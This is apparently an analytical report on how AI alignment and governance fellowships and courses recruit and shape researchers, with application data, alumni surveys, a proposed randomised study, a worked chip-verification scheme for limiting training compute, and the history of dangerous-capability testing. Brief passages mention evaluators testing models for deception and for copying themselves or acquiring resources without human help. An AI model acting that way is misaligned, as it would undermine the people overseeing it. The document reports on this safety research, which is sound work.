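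Other fellowships were closer to government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a three-month fellowship mainly for professionals who want to build their policy skills, and its fellows write policy research and recommendations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service recruits people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and Washington think tanks. Horizon fellows might help draft a bill or prepare a hearing, and may not publish anything under their own names. Employers told MATS Research that technically strong candidates lacked this sort of experience.

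RAND, a large policy research organisation, takes both technical people and policy specialists into its Technology and Security Policy fellowship, where they work on studies of AI and security for government readers. Some fellows come from shorter programmes. In 2024 ERA quoted a RAND fellow who had been at ERA the summer before and said the programme had significantly sped up her move into AI governance.

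The Institute for Law & AI divided its summer 2026 fellowship by jurisdiction and type of question. Law students and legal academics spent 15 weeks on European law, American law and policy, or newer legal problems. A specialist in EU regulation can't easily take over a project on the American constitution, though someone outside the field would call both governance.

MIRI went furthest in making technical governance a subject of its own. By spring 2024 it was shifting from alignment towards technical governance, and two MATS alumni, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, were helping to develop this work. In early 2026 it advertised an eight-week, full-time paid fellowship solely for technical governance research on reducing threats to human survival. Fellows joined a team already working on the subject, so they didn't have to choose between an alignment and a governance cohort. By winter 2027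 Thiergart was a mentor for the MATS data-centre security stream.

### A separate track or a place in a broader one

A named track mainly helps people who don't yet know the field. In the summer round of 2026, an engineer who had read about compute rules could see "Technical Governance" on the MATS form and guess that it was meant for her. In the next round, she had to realise that Policy and Governance included engineering, or that Systems Security included work for regulators. People already in the field would know the mentors' names and find the right stream anyway. Beginners are also the most likely to have come from a course that treated alignment and governance as the only two choices.

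MATS partly makes up for this by letting people apply to as many tracks as they like. An unsure applicant can choose three and read the stream descriptions later. But a track's mentors consider her only if she does well enough in its assessment, and the Policy and Governance track puts more weight on clear writing than an engineer might expect. She may also conclude from a list of 13 mostly non-technical fields that the track is not for her.

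Separate places also protect a subject from competition with other subjects. ERA's technical governance applicants compete mostly with each other for eight to 12 places. In a broader track, the number of technical fellows depends on how many mentors want them each round, so very few might remain if a few mentors left. This hasn't happened at MATS, where half of the governance streams described in August were technical. But MATS doesn't promise to keep that balance, and outsiders would find a change harder to notice because it has no separate technical governance track.

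The argument for broader tracks is that a fellow working on technical governance may have more in common with specialists outside the field than with others in it. Someone measuring the power use of chips could well learn more from the cryptographers and hardware engineers in Systems Security than from someone writing an auditing standard. MATS also describes that track in terms a security engineer would recognise from her job. She may never have heard of technical governance, so she might be more likely to apply for hardware security.

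The change therefore probably helped hardware people, who gained a track built around their skills, and made things harder for machine learning engineers interested in policy. These engineers now have to choose between an Empirical track full of alignment research and a governance track full of lawyers and political scientists, though the work they want is in both. Listing more streams under two tracks, as MATS did with verification, would help them without a separate track.

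ERA's arrangement suits its practice of finding each fellow a supervisor individually. A standards writer and a chip specialist can share a stream but have different mentors, and each can learn from the other what a regulator wants or what a chip can measure. In a programme like MATS, the stream determines the supervisor and most of the daily work, so the track's name matters less after admission and most while people are deciding whether to apply. The clearest test of this would be whether the share of engineers among governance applicants fell between the summer and autumn rounds of 2026.

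## What application, career and survey data show about the two groups

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts summer 2026 applicants by the tracks they chose, and applicants could choose as many as they liked. The counts show how many people who chose technical governance also chose policy work. MATS did not break the tracks down by profession, so the share of engineers is unknown.

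### Applicants who chose several tracks

In all, 2,203 people applied to MATS. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and further scoring reduced the pool to 804. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted in their streams, and MATS made 126 offers.

| Track | Chose it | Reached the final stage | Ranked by at least one stream | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
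| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 (6.4%) |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 (5.2%) |
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 (3.8%) |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 (5.4%) |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 (2.2%) |

One person can appear in several rows, and MATS counted an offer from any stream in each of them. Someone who chose both Empirical and Technical Governance and ended up studying interpretability is therefore among the 20 in the Technical Governance row.

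In its analysis of the policy scoring guide, MATS counted 584 applicants who chose Policy and Strategy, Technical Governance or both. The two tracks' totals add up to 818, so 234 applicants must have chosen both. Of the Technical Governance applicants, 63 per cent also chose Policy and Strategy, about three times the rate among all applicants, which was one in five.

MATS has not published how many of the 373 Technical Governance applicants also chose Empirical, so it is unclear whether the track mostly attracts policy people. Three-quarters of all applicants chose Empirical. If Technical Governance applicants did so at the same rate, about 285 of them were also applying to do alignment research, and the track attracted many people from both alignment and governance. If only a few did, it was mainly a second option for people interested in policy.

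The published totals show only that between 64 and all 584 of these applicants also chose Empirical. The minimum is 64 because only 520 applicants did not choose Empirical. MATS could get the exact number from the spreadsheet column it used for the other counts.

Streams ranked 39 of the 584 applicants, and by the same subtraction, 16 of those 39 had chosen both tracks. Streams therefore ranked 6.8 per cent of the people who chose both, 6.6 per cent of those who chose only Policy and Strategy, and 6.5 per cent of those who chose only Technical Governance. Choosing both evidently made no difference to an applicant's chances of being ranked.

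All these figures need some caution. They come from MATS's internal records, but an unnamed author wrote the analyses in the first person, and MATS does not seem to have published the numbers in a signed report. The page on the policy scoring guide gives about 250 Technical Governance applicants in its introduction and 373 in its results. The larger figure is probably right, since it matches the count by track. With 250, the overlap would be 111 people, or 44 per cent, still about twice the average rate. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* puts 1,059 people in the final stage, not 804. The commentary also contradicts its own tables in places. For example, it states that Compute Infrastructure applicants got through most stages at higher rates than Empirical ones, when they did worse at every stage.

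### What the numbers imply about demand

MATS had enough applicants for technical governance, with 373, but it also had enough for every other track. Completed applications rose from 1,296 in the previous round to 2,210, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The 373 applicants are therefore weak evidence of a gap in the courses.

Only 77 per cent of those who chose Compute Infrastructure, the hardware track, passed the first screen, compared with 95 per cent for Empirical and 91 per cent for Technical Governance. That fits the suspicion that training was scarcest for hardware, though people may also have chosen the track casually as a third or fourth option. The track's six offers are weaker evidence of preparation, because it may have had few mentors.

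Many people applied to work on evaluations, but mostly outside the governance tracks. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* grouped the streams open to Empirical applicants by subject. At the final stage, 699 people applied to at least one of the 11 streams on dangerous-capability evaluations, more than applied to the eight on interpretability or the 13 on control and oversight. Counting only Technical Governance applicants leaves out nearly all of this interest.

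### Different scores for different tracks

MATS used different scoring guides for the two groups. For Empirical applicants, research skills made up 50 per cent of the score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. The technical execution score was 50 per cent machine learning engineering, 30 per cent software engineering and 20 per cent mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant. A historian with a perfect research record could therefore earn at most 30 of the 100 points for research, while an interpretability researcher could earn 50.

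In rating applicants for Policy and Strategy and for Technical Governance, MATS replaced technical execution with analytical communication as a criterion. It also rated each applicant's research experience twice, once for relevance to policy and once for technical relevance. Few applicants were rated distant on both. MATS does not give the weights for this version of the criteria.

The analysis tested how well each score predicted which applicants the streams ranked. It measured the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The governance scores reached 0.71 for Policy and Strategy and 0.75 for Technical Governance, compared with about 0.82 for the Empirical score. Among the governance applicants whom reviewers scored, research skills alone reached 0.79 and analytical communication 0.66. A writing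 test that 82 people took reached 0.53. No stream ranked any of the 91 applicants with low research scores. Mentors seem to have cared more about research ability than about the communication skills that distinguished the governance guide, although these results count rankings by any stream, including alignment ones.

Alignment mentors also differed in the skills they looked for. Interpretability streams favoured mathematics and research skills, while control streams favoured software engineering and soft skills. No skill stood out much for evaluations. MATS therefore selects fellows with different kinds of technical skills, as well as fellows suited to governance, so their skills differ before the programme starts. A survey at the end of the programme would show those differences even if the fellows had learned nothing from it.

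### Views about risk at the time of application

Applicants for summer 2026 also had to rank a set of AI risks. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking, in effect testing whether the applicant agreed with the programme about which problems matter most. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divided 2,199 applicants into fifths by this score. Streams ranked 3.8 per cent of applicants in the lowest fifth and 15.1 per cent in the highest.

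The connection is moderate, at 0.65 on the same scale, and most of it arose before mentors saw any applicants, because people with low scores tended not to reach the final stage. The analysis does not establish that the answer itself caused this. An applicant who has spent two years around AI safety researchers will probably rank the risks as they do and also have a better research record. However, MATS says in its advice page *Getting into the MATS Program* that its strongest candidates demonstrate "clear mission alignment", so agreement with the programme probably had some influence on selection.

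The summer 2026 fellows came disproportionately from people whose ranking had already matched the reference. This is the most direct evidence available that fellows with similar views of AI risk may have held them beforehand, rather than developing them through the seminars and shared housing.

The same question could show whether the two sides differed at the start, because MATS knows how each person ranked the risks and which tracks they chose. The analysis doesn't combine these data. It would need to use the rankings themselves, not just the scores, since two people can both score 70 when one ranks misuse too high compared with the reference and the other ranks economic disruption too high.

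The application form asked which applicants had taken an alignment course and which a governance course, but it swapped the follow-up questions. People who said they had been in a research programme saw the questions about courses, and people who said they had taken a course saw the questions about research programmes, so the details are reliable only for applicants who ticked both. That leaves a count of how many kinds of AI safety activity each person had done, which was almost useless for predicting who would be ranked (0.53).

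### What alumni did next

BlueDot Impact's follow-up of its 2022 alignment course is the most complete account of what happened to one group of students. BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 people it offered places were working on AI safety when it accepted them, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by early 2024. It believed that the 85 newcomers who had already wanted such a career started sooner or did better work because of the course, and it credited the course with most of the other 20 new careers.

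The figures are shares of the 342 people offered a place, and nobody knows how many of them took the course seriously. BlueDot says that in 2022 it had no idea who was doing the readings or attending each session, so the figures may include people who dropped out early. BlueDot looked up everyone's online profiles and sent a survey in January 2024, but it doesn't give the survey's response rate. It also did not follow the 108 applicants it rejected. They would have been an imperfect comparison group, because the organisers had judged them weaker, but better than none. AI safety organisations were hiring more people in those two years, so some of the 108 must have found jobs too.

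The argument from the application forms has a less obvious gap. The 85 newcomers look like strong evidence of selection, but how strong depends on how many other people wrote that they wanted to work in AI safety and then did something else. If 90 people wrote this and 85 of them entered the field, the course was teaching people who were almost certain to enter it anyway, but if 250 people wrote it, ambition alone explains much less.

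BlueDot's follow-up is of limited use for comparing the two communities, mainly because it counted everyone working on "AI safety" together. Its total of 123 would include both an alignment student who went on to write compute rules for a government and one who joined an interpretability team, so it can't show how many students moved from alignment into governance. It also covers only the alignment course.

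MATS's first large alumni survey has a similar difficulty, because its published results have no category for governance. In 2024, 72 people responded, 46 per cent of the alumni of MATS's first four programmes. Of these, 49 per cent were working on AI alignment or control at an organisation and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Governance appears only where alumni describe their plans in their own words. One wanted to continue working on AI policy in the US government, and another was considering governance because it seemed to have a "huge lack of technical knowledge/experience". MATS reported that many respondents were pursuing academia or considering government and policy work, but it did not count them.

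More than half of the alumni did not answer the survey, and people who had left the field had less reason to respond. The alignment figure probably also includes some governance work, because an alumnus who tests models for dangerous capabilities, with results that a government uses, could truthfully have ticked "alignment/control".

A second survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses. MATS advertised more than 450 alumni at about that time, which would make the response rate at most 27 per cent, and it warns that the answers lean towards engaged and successful people. The analysis uses 106 responses and codes employers by type, such as government or academia, but its results table gives figures only for AI safety organisations and leading AI companies. Some of those figures are hard to believe. For one recent group of 18, the table has 94 per cent at AI safety organisations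 and 100 per cent at leading AI companies. The table may count one employer under both headings, or there may be a coding error.

MATS's headline figures don't help either. In 2025 MATS said that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni were working on AI safety or security. It now says that 75 per cent of pre-2026 alumni work on "AI alignment, transparency, and security". The apparent fall may not be a real decline, because the later figure includes people who had only just left. MATS seems aware that its data are weak. In September 2026 it advertised for someone to build a reliable record of what fellows go on to do, and MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026) describes its understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be".

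### Movement between fellowships

LinkedIn profiles come closer to showing whether people move between alignment and governance. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of people who had done at least one of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and IAPS. About one in five had done more than one fellowship, counting some programmes outside the nine.

On the technical side, the strongest links were between MATS and three programmes that often come earlier in a career. Thirteen people had done both MATS and SPAR, nine MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven MATS and ARENA. On the governance side, GovAI had 13 people in common with ERA, nine with IAPS, and seven with Talos, which concentrates on placing fellows in jobs. Links between the two sides were weaker. Six people had done both MATS and ERA, and four MATS and Talos. The link between MATS and GovAI,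 the two largest programmes in the data, is not among the ten strongest, so they had at most four people in common.

The ten strongest links involve 77 moves, and those two cross-links account for ten of them, or 13 per cent. This share may overstate crossing over, because ERA takes technical fellows and some of the six may have done alignment research in both places. It may also understate it, because Clay did not list the weaker links, which could include many more crossings.

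Most of this pattern can be explained by the fact that a second fellowship usually builds on the first, so staying in one track is little evidence that someone has the wrong view of AI safety. But hiring through small networks could still keep the two groups apart over time, even without any help from the courses. Employers interviewed by MATS in late 2025 said that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with the person, or a recommendation from a colleague they trusted. Researchers who have met only alignment mentors will have only alignment references, which may count for less with a think tank that doesn't know those mentors.

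Clay's data cover only the fellowships that people list on LinkedIn, and people are less likely to list the less competitive ones. The data also leave out BlueDot's courses. Only 12 per cent of the fellows had done an earlier fellowship, so most were not following a fixed sequence of programmes.

### What surveys asked

Few surveys have asked alignment and governance researchers the same questions, so there is little survey evidence on whether the two groups see the problem differently. The closest we found is a 2023 survey by Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and were preparing for a meeting of organisers. They wrote to 54 AI safety experts at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, GovAI and MIRI, and 19 replied.

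Eleven respondents worked on governance and eleven on technical problems, including three who did both and are counted in each group. The two groups largely agreed on which people the field most needed. The governance group put information security experts first and current policymakers second. Among technical respondents, information security experts tied with promising doctoral students in machine learning, followed by policymakers and academics in machine learning or computer science. BlueDot's governance course of the same year hardly taught information security.

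The clearest difference was that governance respondents agreed much more strongly that AI safety should include many more people from outside effective altruism. That may have been because they dealt more often with officials who had no connection to the movement, though the survey doesn't show why.

Each group had eight people who weren't also in the other, so one unusual respondent could change a ranking. The organisers warned that the differences might not mean much and that the answers came from experts they already knew, so people who had little contact with effective altruism were largely absent. The questions were about recruitment, not how dangerous AI is or what would make it safe, so a lawyer and an interpretability researcher could both want more security experts but disagree about why.

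Other surveys don't compare the two groups directly. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* had no governance group for comparison. Roughly two-thirds of its alignment researchers seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, which suggests that many don't regard AI risk as a purely technical problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety experts how the field might prevent disaster. They most often mentioned technical solutions, a safety mindset among researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. They were most excited about interpretability, testing models from the outside and governance research. Many of them evidently valued both technical and governance work, but the results aren't broken down by job.

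CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* compared core alignment researchers with the wider community. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts in general and found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. It also cites about 100 earlier interviews in which machine learning researchers preferred technical materials written by people like themselves to philosophical ones. That preference probably influences which course a person chooses.

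### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship can also show whether there are separate communities. In the largest such study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used lists of keywords, and then a language model, to pick out 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same group.

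The existing connections depended on a small number of people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a group rose to 85.8 per cent, and with 400 removed it reached 90.7 per cent. About 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields.

The study's divide between safety and ethics differs from the one between alignment and governance. It defines AI ethics as research on fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI systems, and places both alignment and interpretability under safety. A governance researcher concerned with catastrophic risk might be classed under safety for one paper and ethics for the next, depending on the words used in each. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both lists, so the line between safety and ethics is also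 less sharp than the headline figure suggests.

A similar study of alignment and governance would have to look beyond machine learning conferences, because much governance research comes out as think-tank reports, law review articles and advice to governments. Survey papers with many authors would also distort the results. The paper by Reuel and colleagues mapping technical governance has 33 authors, which creates 528 pairs of co-authors. That is enough to make the two fields look well connected, even though most of those people may never have worked together again. No study of co-authorship or citation between alignment and governance researchers seems to have been published.

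Even a good measure of co-authorship would measure contact, which is only loosely related to agreement. Two people can write a paper together because they disagree, and economists who have never met an alignment researcher may have learned about AI risk from the same books as alignment researchers.

### Separating selection from training

Differences between the two groups can arise when people choose a course, when organisers select applicants, during the teaching, or later, when employers hire them. The evidence is strongest for the first two stages. Most of BlueDot's newcomers to the field had already wanted to enter it, and MATS's applicants were more likely to be accepted if they already ranked the risks as the programme did. When MATS Research asked its summer 2023 scholars what they might have done otherwise, allowing more than one answer, half chose independent research and 46 per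 cent chose studying on their own. Many of them would presumably have become alignment researchers anyway, though perhaps later.

Evidence that training changes people's minds comes mostly from their own accounts. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey wrote that the most valuable part was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", mostly through mentors. Another thought they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure that this was a good thing. In the same survey, 72 per cent called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82 per cent said the same of their peers. A few months with mentors and colleagues from one field could plausibly shape someone's picture of the problem more than eight weeks of reading, which would be a reason to be more suspicious of the fellowships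 than of the courses.

But people are unreliable judges of what changed them, and nobody asked the governance fellows the same thing.

A before-and-after survey would already improve on this. Suppose governance students would give legislation 50 points out of 100 at the start of their course and 60 at the end, while alignment students went from 30 to 35. The final gap is 25 points, but 20 of those were there at the beginning, so the courses can account for at most five. The calculation is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

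(governance after − governance before) − (alignment after − alignment before)

Comparing how much each group changed removes differences that existed at the start, as well as anything that moved both groups equally, such as news of an AI system breaking into a company. But the people who chose governance might already have been drifting towards regulation, and would have moved further even without the course.

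Random assignment would help separate the effects of the courses from differences between the people who choose them. BlueDot, or anyone else running both courses, could ask applicants whether they would accept a place on either one, and randomly assign those who said yes. On applying, in the last week, and a year later, participants would rank the same risks and divide an imaginary budget among alignment research, model testing, compute monitoring and legislation. The organisers would also record what work participants were doing after a year. Any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce would then come from the courses or from what they led to. Because both courses would include engineers and policy people, the results could also show whether software engineers change more when they study with policy staff.

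To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fairly small difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the study would need about 175 people in each course. If people's first answers predicted their later ones with a correlation of 0.7, about 90 in each would be enough, although members of the same discussion group influence each other, which would raise the number needed. BlueDot made 342 offers for the 2022 alignment course alone, so recruitment would be possible if enough applicants were willing to take either course.

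Fellowships would find this harder, since few mentors would accept a fellow chosen by lot. They could instead follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. In summer 2026, MATS put 63 applicants on its waiting list, each wanted by at least one stream. A year later, it could compare those who never got in with the fellows mentors had ranked just above them. Each round would have very few governance applicants to compare, but MATS now runs three rounds a year and could combine them.

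Organisers might reasonably hesitate to put a policy adviser through eight weeks of alignment for an experiment, so the draw should include only volunteers. But the volunteers would be the applicants least committed to one field. An engineer who is curious about both may change her mind easily, and the experiment would provide little evidence about one who would never have considered governance.

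## How compute governance and evaluations policy found their people

Most of the people who shaped compute governance and evaluations policy started before any course or fellowship advertised those subjects. Their careers show which routes worked, but not how many other people looked for a way in and gave up, because those people don't appear in lists of authors or mentors.

Compute governance is the less familiar of the two subjects to a newcomer, and following one proposal in detail makes it easier to see who could do the work.

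### Checking a training run

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers an international agreement to limit the computation used to train any one model. It divides the agreement into rules, an institution to enforce them, and technical means of catching violators. The limit is a proxy for danger, because inspectors can count chips and hours but can't easily measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same proxy. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that the most advanced AI needs large amounts of computing power, that big data centres are hard to hide, and that governments can restrict physical chips in a way they can't restrict data or algorithms.

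*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), written at Harvard, set out an early and unusually detailed five-step scheme for checking how chips are used. It starts from a problem nuclear inspectors also had. The same centrifuges can make uranium for power stations or for bombs, and the same chips can train a useful model or a forbidden one, so inspectors have to find out what the owner did with them.

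1. The countries register the chips. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors can record each one at the factory and follow it from owner to owner.
2. Each chip keeps a log. At random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, software built into the chip briefly stops its work and copies the part of the model held in its memory. The chip records a hash of the copy, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the original numbers can recompute the hash, but nobody can work backwards from it to the model.
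3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, and either visit them or have them brought to a neutral site. They check the serial number, which confirms that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip. Then they read the log and look for signs of tampering.
5. For each hash, the owner has to supply the transcript of the run that produced it. The inspectors test whether that training would really have led to those numbers, and then work out how much computation the run used.

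The copies have to be taken at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just beforehand. The owner doesn't have to hand over the model or the data, because the inspectors would work with hashed transcripts and check them jointly with the owner, using methods that keep the contents secret. An owner who refused to take part would look guilty, much as a company would if it refused a financial audit.

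Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, only one chip from each forbidden run. In Shavit's example, the chips are Nvidia H100s, each doing about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day. A run of 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations then takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips working for a year. If the company owns 100,000 chips, only 0.314 per cent of them took part. Each of those has a 95 per cent chance of having logged at least one copy in the past 30 days, so an inspector who picks a chip at random has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding evidence. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding it at least once, the inspectors need this many inspections over the year:

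ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00314 × 0.95) ≈ 771

They would therefore inspect fewer than one chip in a hundred. The next table gives Shavit's results for runs of other sizes at the same company.

| Training run | Operations | H100 chips needed for a year | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 | 24,300 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 82 | 2,980 |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 314 | 771 |
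| Projected model with a trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,030 | 60 |

Bigger training runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Enforcing a ban on models the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would mean inspecting about a quarter of the company's chips every year, while a limit near the frontier would take only a few visits a month. Shavit also estimated how many inspections it would take to monitor the whole world for runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

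The 90 per cent figure applies only to runs that use at least twice the limit. A copy made before the run reached the limit isn't evidence of a violation, since the owner could have stopped the run there. The inspectors can aim at half the limit instead, but they then have to check about twice as many chips. The work also grows as chips get faster, because a run of a given size then needs fewer of them.

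### What the scheme left unsolved

Shavit presented this as a list of problems for other people to solve. Companies also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling, and he knew of no straightforward way to tell that apart from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the security features that the scheme needs, and governments might not be able to find them. Several companies could evade the scheme by pooling a few chips each. Inspectors can't check a transcript by repeating the training run, because that would take as much compute as the original and might not give exactly the same result.

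The owner also has the chip, and a government with unlimited physical access to it could probably defeat the software inside, which is why Shavit wanted people to inspect the hardware. Other researchers have tried to move the check off the chip. Baker describes network taps like those discussed at the Berkeley workshop, and power meters that estimate how much computing a building is doing so that it can be compared with what the operator declared. The strongest network taps still need redesigned equipment next to the chips.

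These measurements can feed into what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator shows that it didn't have enough spare chip-hours to break the rule. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 6.9 million of those, 300,000 are left over. The run in the earlier example needs about 2.75 million, so it couldn't have fit into that month's unexplained hours. But an operator could spread the run over several months and finish in under ten, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours across months and across data centres.

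The paper also suggests limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, while a finished model can answer text questions with much less data exchange. A cap could therefore let a company serve customers but stop it from using those chips efficiently in a large training run. Nobody would have to identify every program the chips run, though someone would still have to check that the cap is in place.

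*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors could start visiting data centres now if governments let them in. Checking the location of chips remotely would be less intrusive, but it depends on technology inside the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses whether such methods are technically feasible but leaves out the legal, commercial and sovereignty questions that negotiators would have to deal with before the first visit.

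Someone designing even the simplest of these checks has to know something about chip security, how companies train models, and what a suspicious government would accept as proof. No course in 2022 taught all of this.

### The people behind the chip checks

Shavit credited earlier work by Tim Hwang on how computing power might shape the effects of AI, and pointed to two closely related projects. One, led by Girish Sastry, set out why computing power is a useful lever for governments. In the other, Mauricio Baker drew lessons from nuclear arms control for agreements on AI training.

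Baker's career is the best documented. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mauricio Baker*, he earned a bachelor's degree in mathematical and computational science and a master's in computer science at Stanford. He contracted with OpenAI's policy research team, spent two years at RAND, and then began a doctorate in Oxford's engineering department. He therefore trained in computing and learned policy from employers who already worked on it.

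He also almost certainly wrote the 2022 essay on technical work in governance. It first appeared on an online forum under the name Mau, short for Mauricio, and AI Safety Fundamentals later reissued it under its own team's name. The evidence that he helped design the first governance course is more circumstantial. Organisers at Stanford designed it in 2021, and Baker took both his degrees there. If he was one of them, he helped create the separate governance course and then, a year later, warned readers that they were overlooking the work between the two fields. He now mentors fellows in that work.

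The essay also shows how small the group was. Lennart Heim and Sastry, who were both working on compute, gave feedback on the course version. The forum version gave an email address for readers who wanted to meet others doing similar work, and in 2022 that was about the closest thing the field had to a formal way in. Two years later, Baker and Heim both helped write the survey by Reuel and colleagues, which probably helps explain why its definition of technical governance is so close to the essay's.

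Heim trained as a computer engineer and worked at GovAI, where a good part of his job was explaining hardware to policymakers. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a podcast interview, he said that American export controls cover the chips that data centres use to train AI. People thought the controls were about the chips in tanks and rockets, which he said are closer to the one in a washing machine.

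BlueDot's governance course assigned Shavit's paper within months of its publication in March 2023. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* described treaties with "privacy-preserving verification mechanisms" as one way to bring more countries into a cautious coalition. A student could therefore discover the work in 2023, but she would still have had to find a supervisor.

Fellowships provided supervision for people entering the field. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* describes one alumnus, identified only as Naci, who has a master's degree in physics from RWTH Aachen University in Germany. He researched AI hardware and its supply chains first at SPAR, a part-time programme that pairs beginners with mentors, and then under Baker at MATS. According to MATS, he now works on ways to verify how people develop and use AI. Unlike Baker, he could learn the subject from people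 already working in it. His case shows that a physicist could enter the field this way, but one example from a recruitment page doesn't show how often this happens.

By late 2026, someone interested in compute had a choice of supervisors that nobody had in 2022. Besides the autumn stream on data-centre inspections, there was Baker's stream, which he led with Anjay Friedman in Washington and which offered one or two hours of individual meetings a week. MATS's *Mauricio Baker* listed expertise in cybersecurity, machine learning, hardware or arms control as useful, along with experience in the American government. It also mentioned open questions in software and policy as well as hardware. Projects might test whether a particular kind of verification was feasible, or work out what an agency or an AI company could do soon to prepare for it. Janet Egan's stream offered more of a policy route.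 Possible projects in MATS's *Janet Egan* included finding out how far Chinese developers use AI chips through cloud services, which lets them avoid having the hardware in China.

MIRI's technical governance team has taken up some of the problems on Shavit's list. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers six papers for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. One proposes a way to detect training without reading everything on a chip, which would help distinguish training from other work. Another demonstrates that a finished model's output can be reproduced exactly, so an inspector can check it. That is easier than reproducing a training run, so it doesn't settle whether Shavit's transcripts would work. It could still help prove that chips declared as serving customers were doing so. A third examines whether developers could avoid controls by spreading training over many sites. Shavit's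 2023 scheme is still unfinished, but people are now working on separate parts of it.

### Evaluations grew out of alignment research

Most early testers of dangerous capabilities came from alignment. ARC Evals began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leading alignment work at OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, ran the project. In early 2023 her team tested versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether they could acquire resources and copy themselves without human help. ARC Evals later became a separate organisation and took the name METR.

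This work needed people who could run a language model with tools, set it long tasks and work out why it failed. An alignment student could learn much of this without studying governance. Because Barnes mentored at MATS, the alignment track was a reasonable way in for an engineer interested in evaluations, but neither the track's name nor its description indicated that this work mattered for policy.

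Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, came out of MATS more directly. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is a MATS alumnus and has since mentored there. MATS advertises for applicants with a quotation from him saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Nobody can be sure what he would have done otherwise, but founders usually know who introduced them to their colleagues, so this is better evidence than an alumnus's guess about how a fellowship changed his opinions. A programme with hardly any governance content thus helped to start one of the main organisations whose tests inform policy.

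The British government opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute hired experienced researchers from AI companies, and by spring 2024 it also had at least two MATS alumni on its staff. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had helped found GovAI and then worked on governance at OpenAI. Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Alignment and governance people therefore met inside these institutes, whether or not they had taken the same courses.

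MATS could have sent more people into evaluations, but most of its scholars were going into other work. In the winter of 2023–24, 18 per cent of its scholars' research was on evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, compared with 44 per cent on interpretability. MATS expected the evaluations share to be about the same the next summer, at 17 per cent. Before a careers fair, the winter scholars named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as the employers that interested them most. One organiser had the impression that they liked the idea of working at a government institute or a testing organisation, but would rather continue the research they had started.

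### From a test result to a rule

Testers start with a harmful ability, such as breaking into a company's network unaided. They choose tasks that anyone with that ability could do, let the model try each one many times, and count how many it completes. The score alone doesn't oblige anyone to act, so someone also has to decide which score is too high and what the developer must do about it.

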